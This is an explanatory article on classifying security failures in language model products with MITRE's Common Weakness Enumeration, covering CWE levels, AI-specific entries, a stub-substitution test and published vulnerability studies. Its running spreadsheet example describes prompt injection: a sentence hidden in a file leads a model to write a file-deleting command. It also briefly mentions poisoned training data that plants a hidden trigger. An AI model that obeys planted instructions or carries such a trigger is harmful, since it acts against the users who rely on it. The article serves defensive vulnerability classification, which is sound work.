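# Classifying language model system failures with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)

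## What CWE records, and the parts of a language model system

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake in software and hardware that can lead to security problems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it with help from companies, universities and public agencies. Each kind of mistake has a number and a page. For example, CWE-79 covers web pages that include a user's text without first making it harmless. Programmers consult the catalogue to learn what to avoid, makers of scanning tools use its numbers to sort what their tools find, and people who publish security flaws use the numbers to state what went wrong. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries. Most of the other entries help readers navigate the catalogue, and MITRE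 has withdrawn some.

Practitioners use "mapping" to mean choosing the CWE entry that describes the mistake behind a particular flaw. Mapping works best when someone can identify the faulty line of code. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of text, and nobody wrote the rules it follows. Products that use a language model also contain a lot of ordinary code, and a failure can start in the model or in that code.

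### What an entry contains, and what belongs elsewhere

An entry opens with a sentence or two defining the mistake. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, for example, covers a product that never checks whether someone has permission to do what they are trying to do. The entry then lists other names for the mistake, broader and narrower related entries, the harm it tends to cause, the stage of development at which people usually introduce it, examples of faulty code, real cases, and methods of detection and prevention. The mapping notes, on when to use the entry and when to pick another, are worth reading early because an entry's name often sounds broader than its definition.

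A hypothetical example helps distinguish CWE from related schemes. A company sells a spreadsheet assistant. When the user asks for a total, a language model writes a formula, and the product passes it to `eval`, a Python function that runs any text as code. An attacker hides a sentence in a spreadsheet that leads the model to write a command to delete files, and the product runs it.

The weakness is passing unchecked text to `eval`, a mistake that many programs share, and CWE-95 covers it. The vulnerability is the flaw in this one product, say in versions 2.0 to 2.3. It would normally get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list of publicly known flaws kept since 1999. The loss of the files is the impact, which is not a weakness.

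The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, using a formula whose inputs include whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage follows. An international association of security response teams maintains CVSS and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. The same weakness can score high in a product that anyone on the internet can reach and low in one that only administrators can open, so a score does not indicate which CWE entry applies.

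MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that people use to attack AI systems. One technique is prompt injection, for example hiding an instruction in a spreadsheet so that a model acts on it. CWE-1427 also has "prompt injection" as an alternative name, so the phrase can mean either an attacker's technique or a developer's mistake. Only the developer's mistake belongs in a CWE field. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the underlying weaknesses, and that much of the latest research has concentrated on the attacks.

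### Levels and labels

MITRE arranges weaknesses in a tree with four levels, and one branch runs from a very abstract entry down to the `eval` mistake. In CWE, "neutralizing" a text means removing or disarming the parts that another program would treat as commands.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract description of a weakness | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
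| Class | Abstract, and usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-74, the general entry for injection: special elements reach another component intact |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake | CWE-94, code injection: outside input shapes a piece of program code |
| Variant | Tied to a certain type of product, often to one language or technology | CWE-95, eval injection: the input reaches a call that runs text as code |

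The levels differ in how many aspects of a weakness an entry specifies. MITRE counts five of these "dimensions", which are behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class typically specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. A developer who has only CWE-74 knows that some text reached an interpreter with its special elements intact, but not whether the text was in a database query, a web page or a system command, each of which needs a different repair. The catalogue also includes chains, in which one weakness leads to another, and composites, in which several weaknesses must be present at the same time.

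Every entry has a label for mapping:

- **Allowed** entries, such as CWE-95, are open to any mapper whose case fits the definition.
- **Allowed-with-review** is common on classes. The mapper should look for a narrower entry first.
- **Discouraged** entries are real weaknesses that MITRE does not want in vulnerability records, usually because they are too general or because people often misuse them. In the later 4.x releases CWE-74 had this label, and so did CWE-20 (input validation) and CWE-400 (resource consumption), two entries that look tempting for language model failures.
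- **Prohibited** entries must never appear in a mapping. They include every group and every view (a view is a selection of entries for a particular audience), because neither is a weakness.

Mappers often ignore these labels. According to MITRE's summary of its May 2026 podcast episode, three of the people who run CWE and its yearly Top 25 list discuss the common problem of mappers choosing overly broad or discouraged entries, and recommend looking for the underlying weakness instead of the impact. The Top 25 ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are across CVE records, so poor mappings distort it.

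### Who attaches the numbers

The organisation that issues a CVE number, called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), writes the record and can include a CWE number in it. MITRE does not map most vulnerabilities to CWE numbers. Many CNAs are software vendors that report on their own products, while others cover open-source projects or vulnerabilities found by independent researchers. A CNA usually knows the code best, though a vendor may have reasons to describe its own mistake vaguely.

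Other bodies can add to the record later. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began adding CWE numbers and severity scores to some records that lacked them. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in CVE records. NVD analysts add their own CWE numbers, so one vulnerability can have two different CWE numbers from two organisations. The analysts fell far behind the flow of new records in 2024, so a missing CWE number in the NVD is not evidence that a flaw is hard to classify. Anyone judging a mapping should first find out who made it and whether that person could have seen the code.

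### How AI entered the catalogue

People from the CWE and CVE communities set up an Artificial Intelligence Working Group to find and close gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI, according to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*. *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*, an account by the vendor PointGuard AI, places CWE-1426 in version 4.15. That entry covers products that fail to validate a generative model's output. The same release revised the older CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems, such as image classifiers, that an attacker can fool with altered input. Version 4.16, which MITRE (2024) announced on 19 November 2024, added CWE-1427, on prompts that fail to keep outside text separate from a developer's instructions. MITRE revised CWE-1039 again, more heavily, in version 4.17. In version 4.18, dated 9 September 2025, MITRE added CWE-1434,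 on insecure settings for the parameters that control a model's output, and thanked the working group.

MITRE gathered these entries into view 1448, "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products", with version 4.20 on 30 April 2026. The view held 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue, in two groups. The first, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, had four members: CWE-1039, CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434. The second, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, had sixteen. Thirteen of those, including code injection, missing authorization and the upload of dangerous files, apply to all kinds of software.

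The two groups, of four and sixteen entries, add up to more than the view's 17 because CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 were in both. This overlap is odd because MITRE meant one group for weaknesses unique to AI and the other for weaknesses that are frequent in products without any AI. Group membership is therefore weak evidence for or against a mapping. The view also had no entry that dealt directly with the exhaustion of memory, processor time or money, though a language model server consumes all of these at a high rate. An entry that is absent from the view can still apply to an AI product.

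MITRE observes in its notes to the view that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. A mapper who first suspects ordinary code will therefore often be right.

### What version 5.0 changed

The most visible change in CWE 5.0 is that MITRE replaced "category" with "grouping", because people kept confusing categories with classes. Mapping to groupings is still prohibited. For example, MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster*, a former category, now has the heading "Grouping" but is still labelled "prohibited".

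Dimensions used to be a background idea in the definitions of the levels, but entries can now state them in a table. This helps someone choosing between CWE-862 and CWE-285 see how they differ. MITRE lists the behaviour "authorization" for both, but gives the property as "missing" for CWE-862 and "improper" for CWE-285. In CWE usage, "improper" covers both absent and faulty checks.

A new "overlaps" relationship, which MITRE expects to be uncommon, links entries whose scopes partly coincide. It is symmetric, so neither entry is the parent of the other. The new format also supports stages of AI development. Where the usual software stages fit badly, entry writers can use the AI stages to record when a mistake arises, how to detect it and how to prevent it.

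So far, little of this has reached the AI entries. In MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0, CWE-1426 is the only one of the four AI-specific entries with a change to its dimensions. CWE-1427 changed only in its examples, CWE-1039 received a new description, and CWE-1434 did not change.

The comparison records no relationship changes for the AI view or its AI-specific group, so that group kept its four members and gained none of the 16 weaknesses new in 5.0. It does record a relationship change for the group of general weaknesses. MITRE notes such a change at both ends of a link, and ten of the group's sixteen April members (CWE-77, 94, 95, 250, 434, 918, 1336, 1426, 1427 and 1434) have no such note, so those ten are still in the group. The change therefore involves one or more of the other six (CWE-22, 78, 79, 116, 502 and 862) or a new member, and the April list of sixteen can no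 longer be assumed to be current.

Two smaller changes can confuse readers of older records. MITRE removed the familiar nicknames from many titles, so CWE-835, formerly "Loop with Unreachable Exit Condition ('Infinite Loop')", is now "Loop with Unreachable Exit Condition". It also withdrew CWE-377 (temporary files), CWE-391 (unchecked errors) and CWE-613 (session expiry). Tools that need the old data format can use version 4.21, which MITRE released on the same day with parallel content, though some of the new information appears there only as notes.

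### One request through a language model system

The spreadsheet assistant also illustrates the parts of a language model system. Suppose the user uploads a supplier's price list and asks for the total of column C.

The **API server** receives the request over the network. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. The request contains the question and the file, and may also contain settings, such as the maximum length of the reply. The server checks who is calling and should also check that the file and settings are acceptable.

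The application then assembles everything the model should see: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the text of the price list, and descriptions of the available tools. The **chat template** combines these into a single string, called the prompt, and adds markers to show where the developer's text, the user's turn, and other parts begin.

The **tokenizer** splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a number. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. A thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, and in most systems the prompt and the reply share it. If the window is 128,000 tokens and the price list brings the prompt to 120,000, at most 8,000 remain for the reply.

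Many requests share the same processors. The **scheduler** picks which requests run next and keeps the others in a queue. While a request runs, the server typically holds intermediate results in memory for each of the request's tokens, so one very long request takes up memory that many short ones could use.

The **model** takes the sequence of numbers and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the cells of the price list are all in that one sequence. Training makes a model more likely to act on the developer's text than on a sentence in a cell, but nothing in the computation guarantees that it will.

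The **decoding loop** produces a whole reply by picking one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the sequence and running the model again. It stops when the model produces a special stop token, the reply reaches the output cap (the most tokens the server allows for one request), or the context window is full. The choice of token is usually partly random, and settings such as "temperature" control how random, so the same question can get different replies.

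The **output parser** converts the tokens back into text and looks for structure in it, in this case a request to use the calculator with a certain formula. The calculator is a **tool**, an ordinary program that the application runs in response to the model's output, and it contains the call to `eval`. The application adds the tool's result to the conversation and repeats the sequence from the chat template until the model produces a final answer. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly in this way and uses its output to choose the tools and the next steps.

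All of these parts except the model are conventional code, and most of them make up the serving software. Untrusted data gets in at several places:

| Data | Who can influence it | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Question and settings | The caller | API server |
| Uploaded files, web pages, emails | Whoever wrote them, often a stranger to the caller | The prompt, through the chat template |
| The model's reply | Anyone whose text is in the context window, and chance | Output parser, then the tools |
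| Results from tools | The outside service, or the author of the data that the tool fetched | The next prompt |
| Model weights, tokenizer files, chat template | The publisher of the model | The server's start-up, before any request |

The model's reply is the untrusted input that developers most easily overlook, because it comes from inside their own system. In its definition of CWE-1426, MITRE describes a generative model as a component "whose behaviors and outputs cannot be directly controlled". A tool that receives such output needs to handle it as cautiously as text taken straight from the internet.

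Many of the general weaknesses in MITRE's AI view map clearly to parts of this path. Missing authorization (CWE-862) and server-side request forgery (CWE-918) both belong at the API server. In server-side request forgery, a caller supplies a web address and the server fetches it from inside the company's network. Publishers often ship a model with a chat template, which is a small program in a template language and can allow template injection (CWE-1336). Loading model weights stored in some formats can run code on the server, a case of unsafe deserialization (CWE-502).

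## Locating the fault: ordinary code, the model, or the way they are joined

A mapper usually starts from an account of a failure, such as a security advisory, bug report or customer complaint. These accounts mostly cover what an attacker did and what happened next, because outsiders can see those parts. A CWE entry describes the developers' mistake rather than the attack or its consequences, so the mapper first has to work out what that mistake was and which part of the system contains it.

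### Separating attack, weakness and impact

Consider the sentence "a crafted prompt makes the service unavailable". The attack is the sending of the crafted prompt, and the impact is the outage. The sentence names no weakness, because nothing in it concerns what the developers did wrong. Several different mistakes would fit it:

- The tokenizer crashes on a rare character and takes the server down with it.
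- The output parser uses a search pattern that needs minutes to get through certain text.
- The developers set no output cap, so a few very long replies occupy every processor.
- The scheduler lets one request block all the others.

These mistakes need different repairs in different files and map to different CWE entries. A mapper who sees the word "unavailable" and picks CWE-400, on resource consumption, has classified only the impact, not the mistake that caused it. Likewise, "prompt injection" in such an account often names only the attack.

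Rewriting the account as a sentence of the form "Because …, someone who … can cause …" helps locate the fault. The first gap has to hold something a developer did or failed to do. For the spreadsheet assistant, the sentence would be "Because the product passes the model's formula to `eval` without checking it, someone who hides an instruction in a spreadsheet can cause the loss of files." An opening such as "Because the model is vulnerable to crafted prompts" only repeats the attack.

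If the account does not fill the first gap, the mapper can turn to the patch or to the proof of concept, a small demonstration of the attack that researchers often publish. The patch is usually more informative because it shows which lines the developers changed. It is not conclusive, because developers sometimes fix the place where a problem surfaced rather than its origin.

### The substitution test

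The mapper still has to decide whether the mistake is in ordinary code, in the model, or in the code that acts on the model's output. The tester can often settle this by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that accept any prompt and return text chosen in advance, and then repeating the attack with everything else unchanged.

| What produces the text | When the failure occurs | Where the fault lies | Possible entries |
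|---|---|---|---|
| A stub that returns fixed, harmless text | Already at this stage | Ordinary code | CWE-22, CWE-502, CWE-918 |
| A stub that returns hostile text | Only from this stage on | The code that handles the model's output | CWE-89, CWE-95, CWE-1426 |
| The real model | Only at this stage | Probably the model or its settings | CWE-1039, CWE-1434, or none |

In the spreadsheet assistant, the first stub might answer every prompt with "The total is 412". The files survive, so the upload and the API server are probably not the cause. The second stub returns a formula that contains a command to delete files, and the files disappear. The fault is therefore in the code that passes the formula to `eval`, and it would exist whether the formula came from an attacker, a model's mistake or a tester.

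The last row of the table takes more work because a model's replies vary. The tester has to put the real model back and repeat the request many times. Changing one setting at a time, such as the temperature, then helps show whether the settings or the model caused the failure. If the failure stops at a safer setting, CWE-1434 is a candidate. If it continues at every setting, the likely cause is something the model learned, as when a model recites a private record from its training data. CWE may have no entry that describes such a failure well.

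Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a similar criterion to real cases. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI products. Five security researchers then traced how each attack travelled from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, and asked whether the attack needed a language model to act along the way. They judged that 116 of the vulnerabilities involved language model systems, and that only 41 of those needed the model. When they tested repairs for these 41, they replayed fixed hostile text instead of calling a live model, so that chance would not affect the results.

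One of the 41, CVE-2024-12911, is a fault in output handling. It affected LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data sources. The library ran database queries written by the model, so a query containing the command `ATTACH DATABASE` could create files on the machine. An AI repair tool tried to fix this by searching the model's text for dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries containing a name like "attach". The developers' patch made the database refuse the attach operation itself, which works whether a person or a program wrote the query.

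The easiest mistake in this test is to put the stub in the wrong place. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes an automated search for faults in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that run models for many users at once. The researchers sent each program a stream of valid, simultaneous requests for eight hours. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. In the most security-sensitive group, the server corrupted the intermediate results it kept in memory or failed to isolate one request from another. A stub that replaces the whole inference server keeps no such results, so the failure would disappear and the tester would wrongly blame the model. It is safer to keep the server and swap in a very small model. The researchers used one with about half a billion parameters.

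A stub can also reproduce a complaint without showing a fault in output handling. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, a stub that returns wrong advice will produce the same complaint, but no ordinary code could have distinguished good advice from bad. The second row of the table applies only when the surrounding code could have made the text harmless, as it can with a command, a file path or a piece of a web page.

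When a test with hostile text finds no fault, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the tester can try only some of the texts a model might write. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the texts they replayed, and they leave aside whether an attacker could get a live model to produce them. That question matters for severity but has little bearing on which CWE entry describes the mistake.

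Finally, only someone who can run the product can replace the model in it. An outsider studying a hosted service must instead trace the attack through the advisory and the patch, asking at each step whether any other text would have worked as well.

### Ordinary faults in AI products

Some failures need no experiment because they happen before the model has written anything. Loading a model file is the clearest case. Python programs often save data with pickle, a format whose files contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call functions, so an attacker can make a file that runs code on the machine that loads it.

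PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, opens such files with `torch.load`. The function's `weights_only=True` setting should limit a file to simple contents such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (grids of numbers), according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou then found that a hostile file could run code even with the setting on, according to the GitHub advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a database record drawn from the CVE list, classifies the flaw as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, as does NIST.

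The mapping to CWE-502 is easy here. The vulnerability was in PyTorch, because an application that turned the setting on had followed the documentation. If an application turned the setting off and then loaded strangers' files, the vulnerability would be in the application, but CWE-502 would still be the right entry.

The same weakness occurs between processes. Large models often run on several machines that pass data to each other, and programmers have sometimes used pickle for this because it can carry almost any Python object. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a case in Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines. In Ray 2.9.1, the client and server used pickle to exchange data over a network port. Anyone who could reach the port could send a malicious object and run code on the server without logging in.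 A compromised server could then send malicious objects to every client that connected to it.

They also describe CVE-2024-5480, a flaw in the part of PyTorch that lets one machine call functions on another. A worker could send the master an object that named a dangerous function, such as `eval`, and the master would run that function. Both examples come from distributed training, but an inference server that spreads one model over several machines has the same weakness if it unpickles whatever arrives. The usual fix is to switch to a format that can carry only data and to verify the sender.

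Other cases have still less to do with the model. Ma and colleagues use CVE-2024-7034, a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models, as an example of path traversal and file-writing bugs that an attacker can reach through ordinary API requests. In path traversal (CWE-22), a program adds a file name supplied by the caller to a folder's path. Each `../` in the name moves up one folder, so a name with enough of them lets the caller read or overwrite files outside the permitted folder. The standard repair is to work out the full path first and refuse it if it falls outside that folder.

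CVE-2024-6587 affected LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers a single interface to many companies' models. Ma and colleagues cite it as a case of server-side request forgery (CWE-918) in which the attacker controls the server's request directly through a parameter or configuration field. This mistake is easy to make in a gateway, because a gateway's purpose is to forward requests. If a caller can choose the address, the gateway may send the operator's access key for a model provider to a server that the caller owns. Developers normally prevent this with a list of permitted addresses.

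The fault in each of these cases would remain if the model were replaced with a stub, so the mapper can use the CWE entries exactly as for software without a language model.

### Counts of CWE types in AI software

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "vllm", and found 295 advisories. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) had 22 each, and path traversal had 18. The researchers found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models among the 99 different CWE numbers.

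This evidence is weaker than it sounds because advisory writers have to choose from existing CWE numbers, so counting those numbers cannot reveal a type of mistake that CWE lacks. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories about packages unrelated to language models.

Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects and read the reports, demonstrations and patches instead of relying on the labels. They classed 81.5% as traditional software flaws and the other 18.5% as specific to language models. Their definition of the second group is broad and includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialization in model loading, because they consider model files peculiar to these systems. By contrast, Ma and colleagues call CVE-2024-11394, a deserialization flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a conventional weakness because it takes effect while the file loads and no model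 has to run. Counting only the flaws in which a product trusted a model's output too much reduces the language-model-specific share of Wang and colleagues' sample from 18.5% to 4.5%.

| Study | Sample | Most common weaknesses | Share tied to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects | Path traversal 22.9%, injection 17.2%, access control 14.4% | 18.5%, or 4.5% for trust in model output alone |
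| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories | CWE-94 in about 8%, CWE-77 and CWE-502 in about 7% each | Not counted |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records for 230 components | CWE-94, 89, 74 and 77 make up 65.9% of the 41 that need a model | 41 records, or 1.4% |

About two thirds of the 41 vulnerabilities that need a model are forms of injection, where text becomes part of a program, a query or a command. Path traversal and request forgery, both common among the flaws that do not need a model, are much less prominent here. This makes sense because a model usually contributes to an attack by writing text that another program then runs. CWE-74, which MITRE has discouraged as too general, is also among the leading entries in this group, so some mappers probably stopped before reaching the entry for the specific kind of injection.

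All three studies draw mainly on public vulnerability records for open-source projects. These records rarely cover cases where a model leaks private data or gives dangerous advice, so the studies cannot show how often models fail. They do show that a person mapping a published vulnerability is likely to be dealing with a flaw in ordinary code. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to sort packages by hand. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents for a similar task, sorting CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself.

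### The dispute over AI as ordinary software

People in the field disagree about how far these results go. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post for CISA, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and should meet the same security standards as any other. They wanted AI developers to protect programs that read model files against hostile code, and to use CVE numbers. In its notes on AI weaknesses, MITRE cites the post and Jonathan Spring's talk "AI Systems Are Software Systems", which is listed in the VulnCon 2026 programme.

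Their main argument is that defending a model against inputs crafted by studying it achieves little while an attacker can break into the server through a known flaw and change the model's output directly. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this. They examined 63,243 language model services that were publicly accessible on the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability.

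Lai and Spring accept that some problems specific to AI will remain after developers have adopted the standard practices. Their example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it, such as one that hides an object from security camera software. They describe these inputs as conceptually similar to CWE-20, improper input validation, but different in practice.

Supporters of a separate approach point to failures that cannot be traced to ordinary code. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that attacks on AI target data and algorithms, while traditional attacks target code, and that many security tools fail because they are designed for programs that behave the same way every time. The vendor sells AI security products, so it has an interest in drawing this distinction, but its point about code is serious. When a model reproduces a private record, no single weight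 is wrong in the way that a missing check in code is wrong. Developers may reduce the problem by retraining the model or filtering its replies, but neither is a patch that users can install and be sure has worked.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "flaw", which is wider than "vulnerability" and means a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw does not require a faulty line of code, or even an attacker. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting AI problems and found that they differ in what they accept and seldom work together. Four of the 12 take only vulnerabilities. When a flaw affects many companies' models, its finder has to report it to each company separately, so Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one report to several recipients.

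This proposal is more compatible with CWE than it may seem. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and the security professionals among them stressed that a new form should work with CVE and CWE. Shifat and colleagues also support using CWE alongside another scheme. They gave 100 advisories a second label from a list of ten risks for language model applications, published by the security organisation OWASP. Supply chain problems applied to 44%, excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom to act) to 20%, and prompt injection to 18%. In their view, readers need both the CWE number, which identifies the defect in the code, and the OWASP label, which describes how a model came to expose it.

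A deeper disagreement is over what counts as a weakness. Conventional programs try to keep instructions separate from the data they work on, and many CWE entries describe failures to do so. Robust Intelligence, which helped lead the CWE AI Working Group, argues in *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security through the Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) that AI systems generally lack this separation, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify. MITRE treats the difference as less important. It says CWE describes most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, which can come from design, code, configuration or data, including what a model learned from data.

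On that view, a model failure without a faulty line of code could still be a weakness. The obstacle is practical, because nobody has yet described many such failures as mistakes that a developer could avoid. In its research-gap note, MITRE adds that, as of version 4.20, the working group still had difficulty telling attacks from weaknesses despite many discussions, and that research focused on the weaknesses is at an early stage. MITRE also suggests that a high-level pillar or class might still apply when a weakness is unique to AI. This advice is in tension with its warnings against broad entries, so a mapper who follows it should add a sentence on what went wrong.

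Lai and Spring's position is more useful for the first step of a mapping. Most published vulnerabilities in AI products have a faulty line of code, including the 41 that need a model, since Ma and colleagues found a code patch for each of them. Those patches were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the other 75 vulnerabilities. These findings can't be extended to every model failure, because a failure that nobody could patch was unlikely to enter the sample.

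### Which AI problems get a CVE record

The dispute affects the CVE list in practice, because the public usually sees a CWE number as a field in a CVE record. The CVE Program published guidance, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, on 18 February 2025. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, an AI working group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE numbers, and the Board planned a blog post on the group's findings.

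According to other CVE Board minutes, the group's draft playbook for organisations that release AI products concentrated on model deserialization bugs and prompt injection. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. Those at the meeting also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits, the same difficulty that MITRE describes for CWE.

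NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the firmer position that a model should almost never get its own CVE number. NVIDIA asks whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that a number would help its users find and fix it. In almost all cases, it answers no to both. It compares a model to a database during an SQL injection attack, where the database runs the query as designed and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker write the query. One possible exception is a model whose training data was deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the result is a specific file that users can identify and remove.

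The second question is a useful test. The PyTorch flaw passes easily because users could check their version and upgrade, but the general tendency of language models to follow instructions hidden in documents does not, because giving it a number would not help anyone work out what to install.

The first question is harder to apply. A database has a specification, so people can agree on whether it worked as designed. Nobody specifies a language model's replies in that detail, and almost any reply counts as "normal inference" because the model computed it from its weights. The answer is therefore almost always "no", even for a model that its publisher trained to refuse certain requests and advertised as doing so.

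NVIDIA's argument is also about CVE and does not settle what CWE should contain. One could agree that a model's tendency to leak training data should not get a CVE number and still want a CWE entry for training a model without first removing private records from the data. If a failure has no CVE record, the mapper can still write the CWE number, or a note that none fits, in the developer's bug tracker or in a flaw report.

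## Mapping failures to validate input

A failure traced to ordinary code usually has a narrower entry than CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, which often looks like the obvious choice but is too broad to be a good final answer. Almost every attack begins with input that the product should have refused, so a mapper can describe almost any vulnerability as a failure to validate something.

### The definition and mapping notes of CWE-20

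CWE-20 covers a product that receives input but fails to check, or incorrectly checks, that the input has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. GCVE's *CWE-20 Improper Input Validation*, a page in a European vulnerability database, reproduces the version 5.0 text. The input may be raw data, such as a string or a file, or metadata, such as a file's stated size. MITRE lists eleven kinds of property that a product may need to check. Some are simple, such as a quantity or a data type, while others are harder to define, such as conformance with business rules.

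MITRE records changes to the entry's description, relationships and mapping notes between versions 4.20 and 5.0, but they make little difference to a mapper, and advice based on version 4.20 still holds. The defining sentence is the same as in MITRE's *CWE-20*, the April 2026 version of the page. The list of properties is now in "Technical Nuance", a field MITRE created for finer technical distinctions. The only change to the reasons and comments in the mapping notes is a corrected spelling mistake. The parent entry and the five weaknesses that CWE-20 can lead to are also the same, so the relationship change must be elsewhere, perhaps in the groupings that include CWE-20.

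MITRE labels CWE-20 "discouraged" for four reasons. Mappers use it in reports with little information, even when a narrower entry or more detail is available. It is not useful for studying trends. It is very abstract, because it is only one level below a pillar. Mappers also often choose it when the mistake was in how the product transformed its input.

A record from July 2026 illustrates the first reason. CVE-2026-60650, a flaw in Oracle's WebCenter Content, is mapped to CWE-20. Oracle's description covers the affected versions, the access an attacker needs and the result, a takeover of the product. It does not identify an input or a missing check, so developers can't tell from the CWE number what to fix. GCVE lists 18,437 vulnerabilities with this number. CWE-20 was also in every Top 25 list from 2019 to 2025, but the entry is too broad for a high rank to show developers which checks they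 tend to forget.

Even careful analysts sometimes choose CWE-20. View 1003 is a reduced selection of entries that MITRE keeps for databases such as the NVD. In April 2026 it placed only two entries under CWE-20, one for quantities (CWE-1284) and one for array indexes (CWE-129), so an analyst using that view has no closer match for a missing syntax check. The CNA can use the whole catalogue, so anyone judging such a mapping should check whether the CNA chose a narrower entry.

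### Validation and neutralization

In CWE, "validation" means only checking whether input is already acceptable, without changing it. Many practitioners also use the word for filtering (CWE-790), which removes dangerous parts, and for encoding or escaping (CWE-116), which marks special characters so that the next program reads them as plain text. Filtering and escaping are forms of neutralization, and a product that gets them wrong has a different weakness from one that fails to validate input.

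MITRE illustrates the difference between validation and neutralization with a surname that a program inserts into a database query. "O'Reilly" is a real name and should pass validation, but its apostrophe can end the quoted text early and cause the database to treat what follows as part of the command. Rejecting the name would turn away a real customer, and deleting the apostrophe would store the wrong name. The program has to neutralize the input by escaping the apostrophe or sending the name separately from the query. Failure to do so maps to CWE-89, SQL injection.

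A practical test is whether a legitimate value could contain the dangerous characters. If so, checking for those characters cannot separate good values from bad ones, and the mistake is probably in neutralization. Otherwise, a check would have been enough. For example, if a customer number consists only of digits, a program that enforces this also prevents SQL injection through that field, as MITRE points out. If the program omits the check and also builds its query carelessly, the validation and neutralization entries both describe a real mistake, and the mapper has to decide which one comes first.

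The boundary between validation and neutralization is unsettled even within the catalogue. CWE-20 is a child of the pillar CWE-707, Improper Neutralization, although MITRE distinguishes validation from filtering and escaping in the mapping notes. MITRE is still refining these concepts and warns that the link between the two entries may change.

### One API request, field by field

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's server accepts six fields from a caller. A developer can specify a check for each field before the first request arrives.

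| Field | Value to refuse | Check | Entry if the check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of completions | 0, −3 or one billion | A whole number from 1 to a fixed maximum | CWE-1284, quantity |
| Output cap | 50,000 when only 8,000 tokens remain | The prompt and the cap fit in the context window together | CWE-1288, consistency |
| Temperature | The word "warm" | A number | CWE-1287, type |
| Message list | A reference to attachment 7 when there are two | The position exists | CWE-1285, index |
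| Image | A header that states 50,000 by 50,000 pixels | The stated dimensions are below a limit | CWE-1284, quantity |
| Response schema | A schema with a missing bracket | The schema follows the rules of its format | CWE-1286, syntax |

These narrower entries are bases, the level MITRE prefers for mapping. MITRE reworded the descriptions of CWE-1284, 1286, 1287 and 1288 in version 5.0, but not that of CWE-1285, so a mapper should read the current text of those four before relying on an older summary.

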